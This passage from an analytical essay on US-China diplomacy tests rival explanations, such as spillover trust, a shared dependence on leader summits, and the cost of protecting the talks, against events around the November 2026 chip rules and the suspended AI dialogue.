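If trust had been carrying over from AI, the AI talks would have made nuclear and health officials more willing to rely on the other side. After the suspension, these officials would gradually become more cautious, perhaps over several months, even though the chip rules had nothing to do with their work. The incident channel might do better at first. The people at each end would still know each other, so Beijing would probably believe the warning about the power company.

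A common cause would mean that cooperation on all these issues depends on whether the presidents still want their next summit. If they do, the nuclear talks would continue, officials would respond on the channel, and the AI dialogue would resume in time for the leaders to announce it. If they cancel the summit, nuclear, health and AI work would slow at the same time.

Keeping the issues separate would already have failed in one respect, since a quarrel over chips had stopped talks about safety. But a narrower separation could still hold. Beijing might close the dialogue but keep responding on the incident channel, and nuclear and health officials would carry on because their work had never depended on AI. This is roughly the minimum arrangement that Triolo has in mind. As long as the summits continued, it would look much like a common cause. Only a cancelled summit would show the difference,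 because separate work should continue without it.

If the AI talks depended on the wider relationship, trouble would show before the suspension, in postponed nuclear meetings and slow replies on the channel. The warning about the power company might go unanswered, like the call the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, made to his Chinese counterpart about the spy balloon in 2023. Kimmel reports that the Chinese military did not connect that call, although it was made on a line meant for crises. Only an improvement in the whole relationship would solve these problems, not new contact points or better technical staff.

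The cost explanation makes its clearest prediction about Washington. If American officials had been going easy on China to protect the AI talks, for instance by saying little about Chinese hacking, they would have less reason to hold back after the suspension. They would probably adopt tougher measures and perhaps take a harder line in the nuclear talks. Washington might instead relax the chip rules to restart the AI talks, which would teach Beijing that suspending talks wins concessions. CSIS describes American analysts who regard cooperation with China as a trap for this reason.

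A mild version of this test came in November 2026, when Washington issued the chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing threatened countermeasures only if the United States enforced the rules, as Stanciuc reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). It did not suspend the AI talks. The week after the summit, it extended its pause on a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

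Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Hindustan Times that Beijing wanted to uphold what the two presidents had agreed and was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. He did not mention the AI talks as a reason for restraint. His explanation best fits a common cause, in which both governments' efforts to protect the truce and the next summit help the AI talks along with other issues.

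The timing of the rules also counts somewhat against the cost explanation, because an administration determined to protect the AI talks could have waited a week. But NDTV reports that the rules came out of divisions within the administration, so they may not show what Trump himself was willing to risk.
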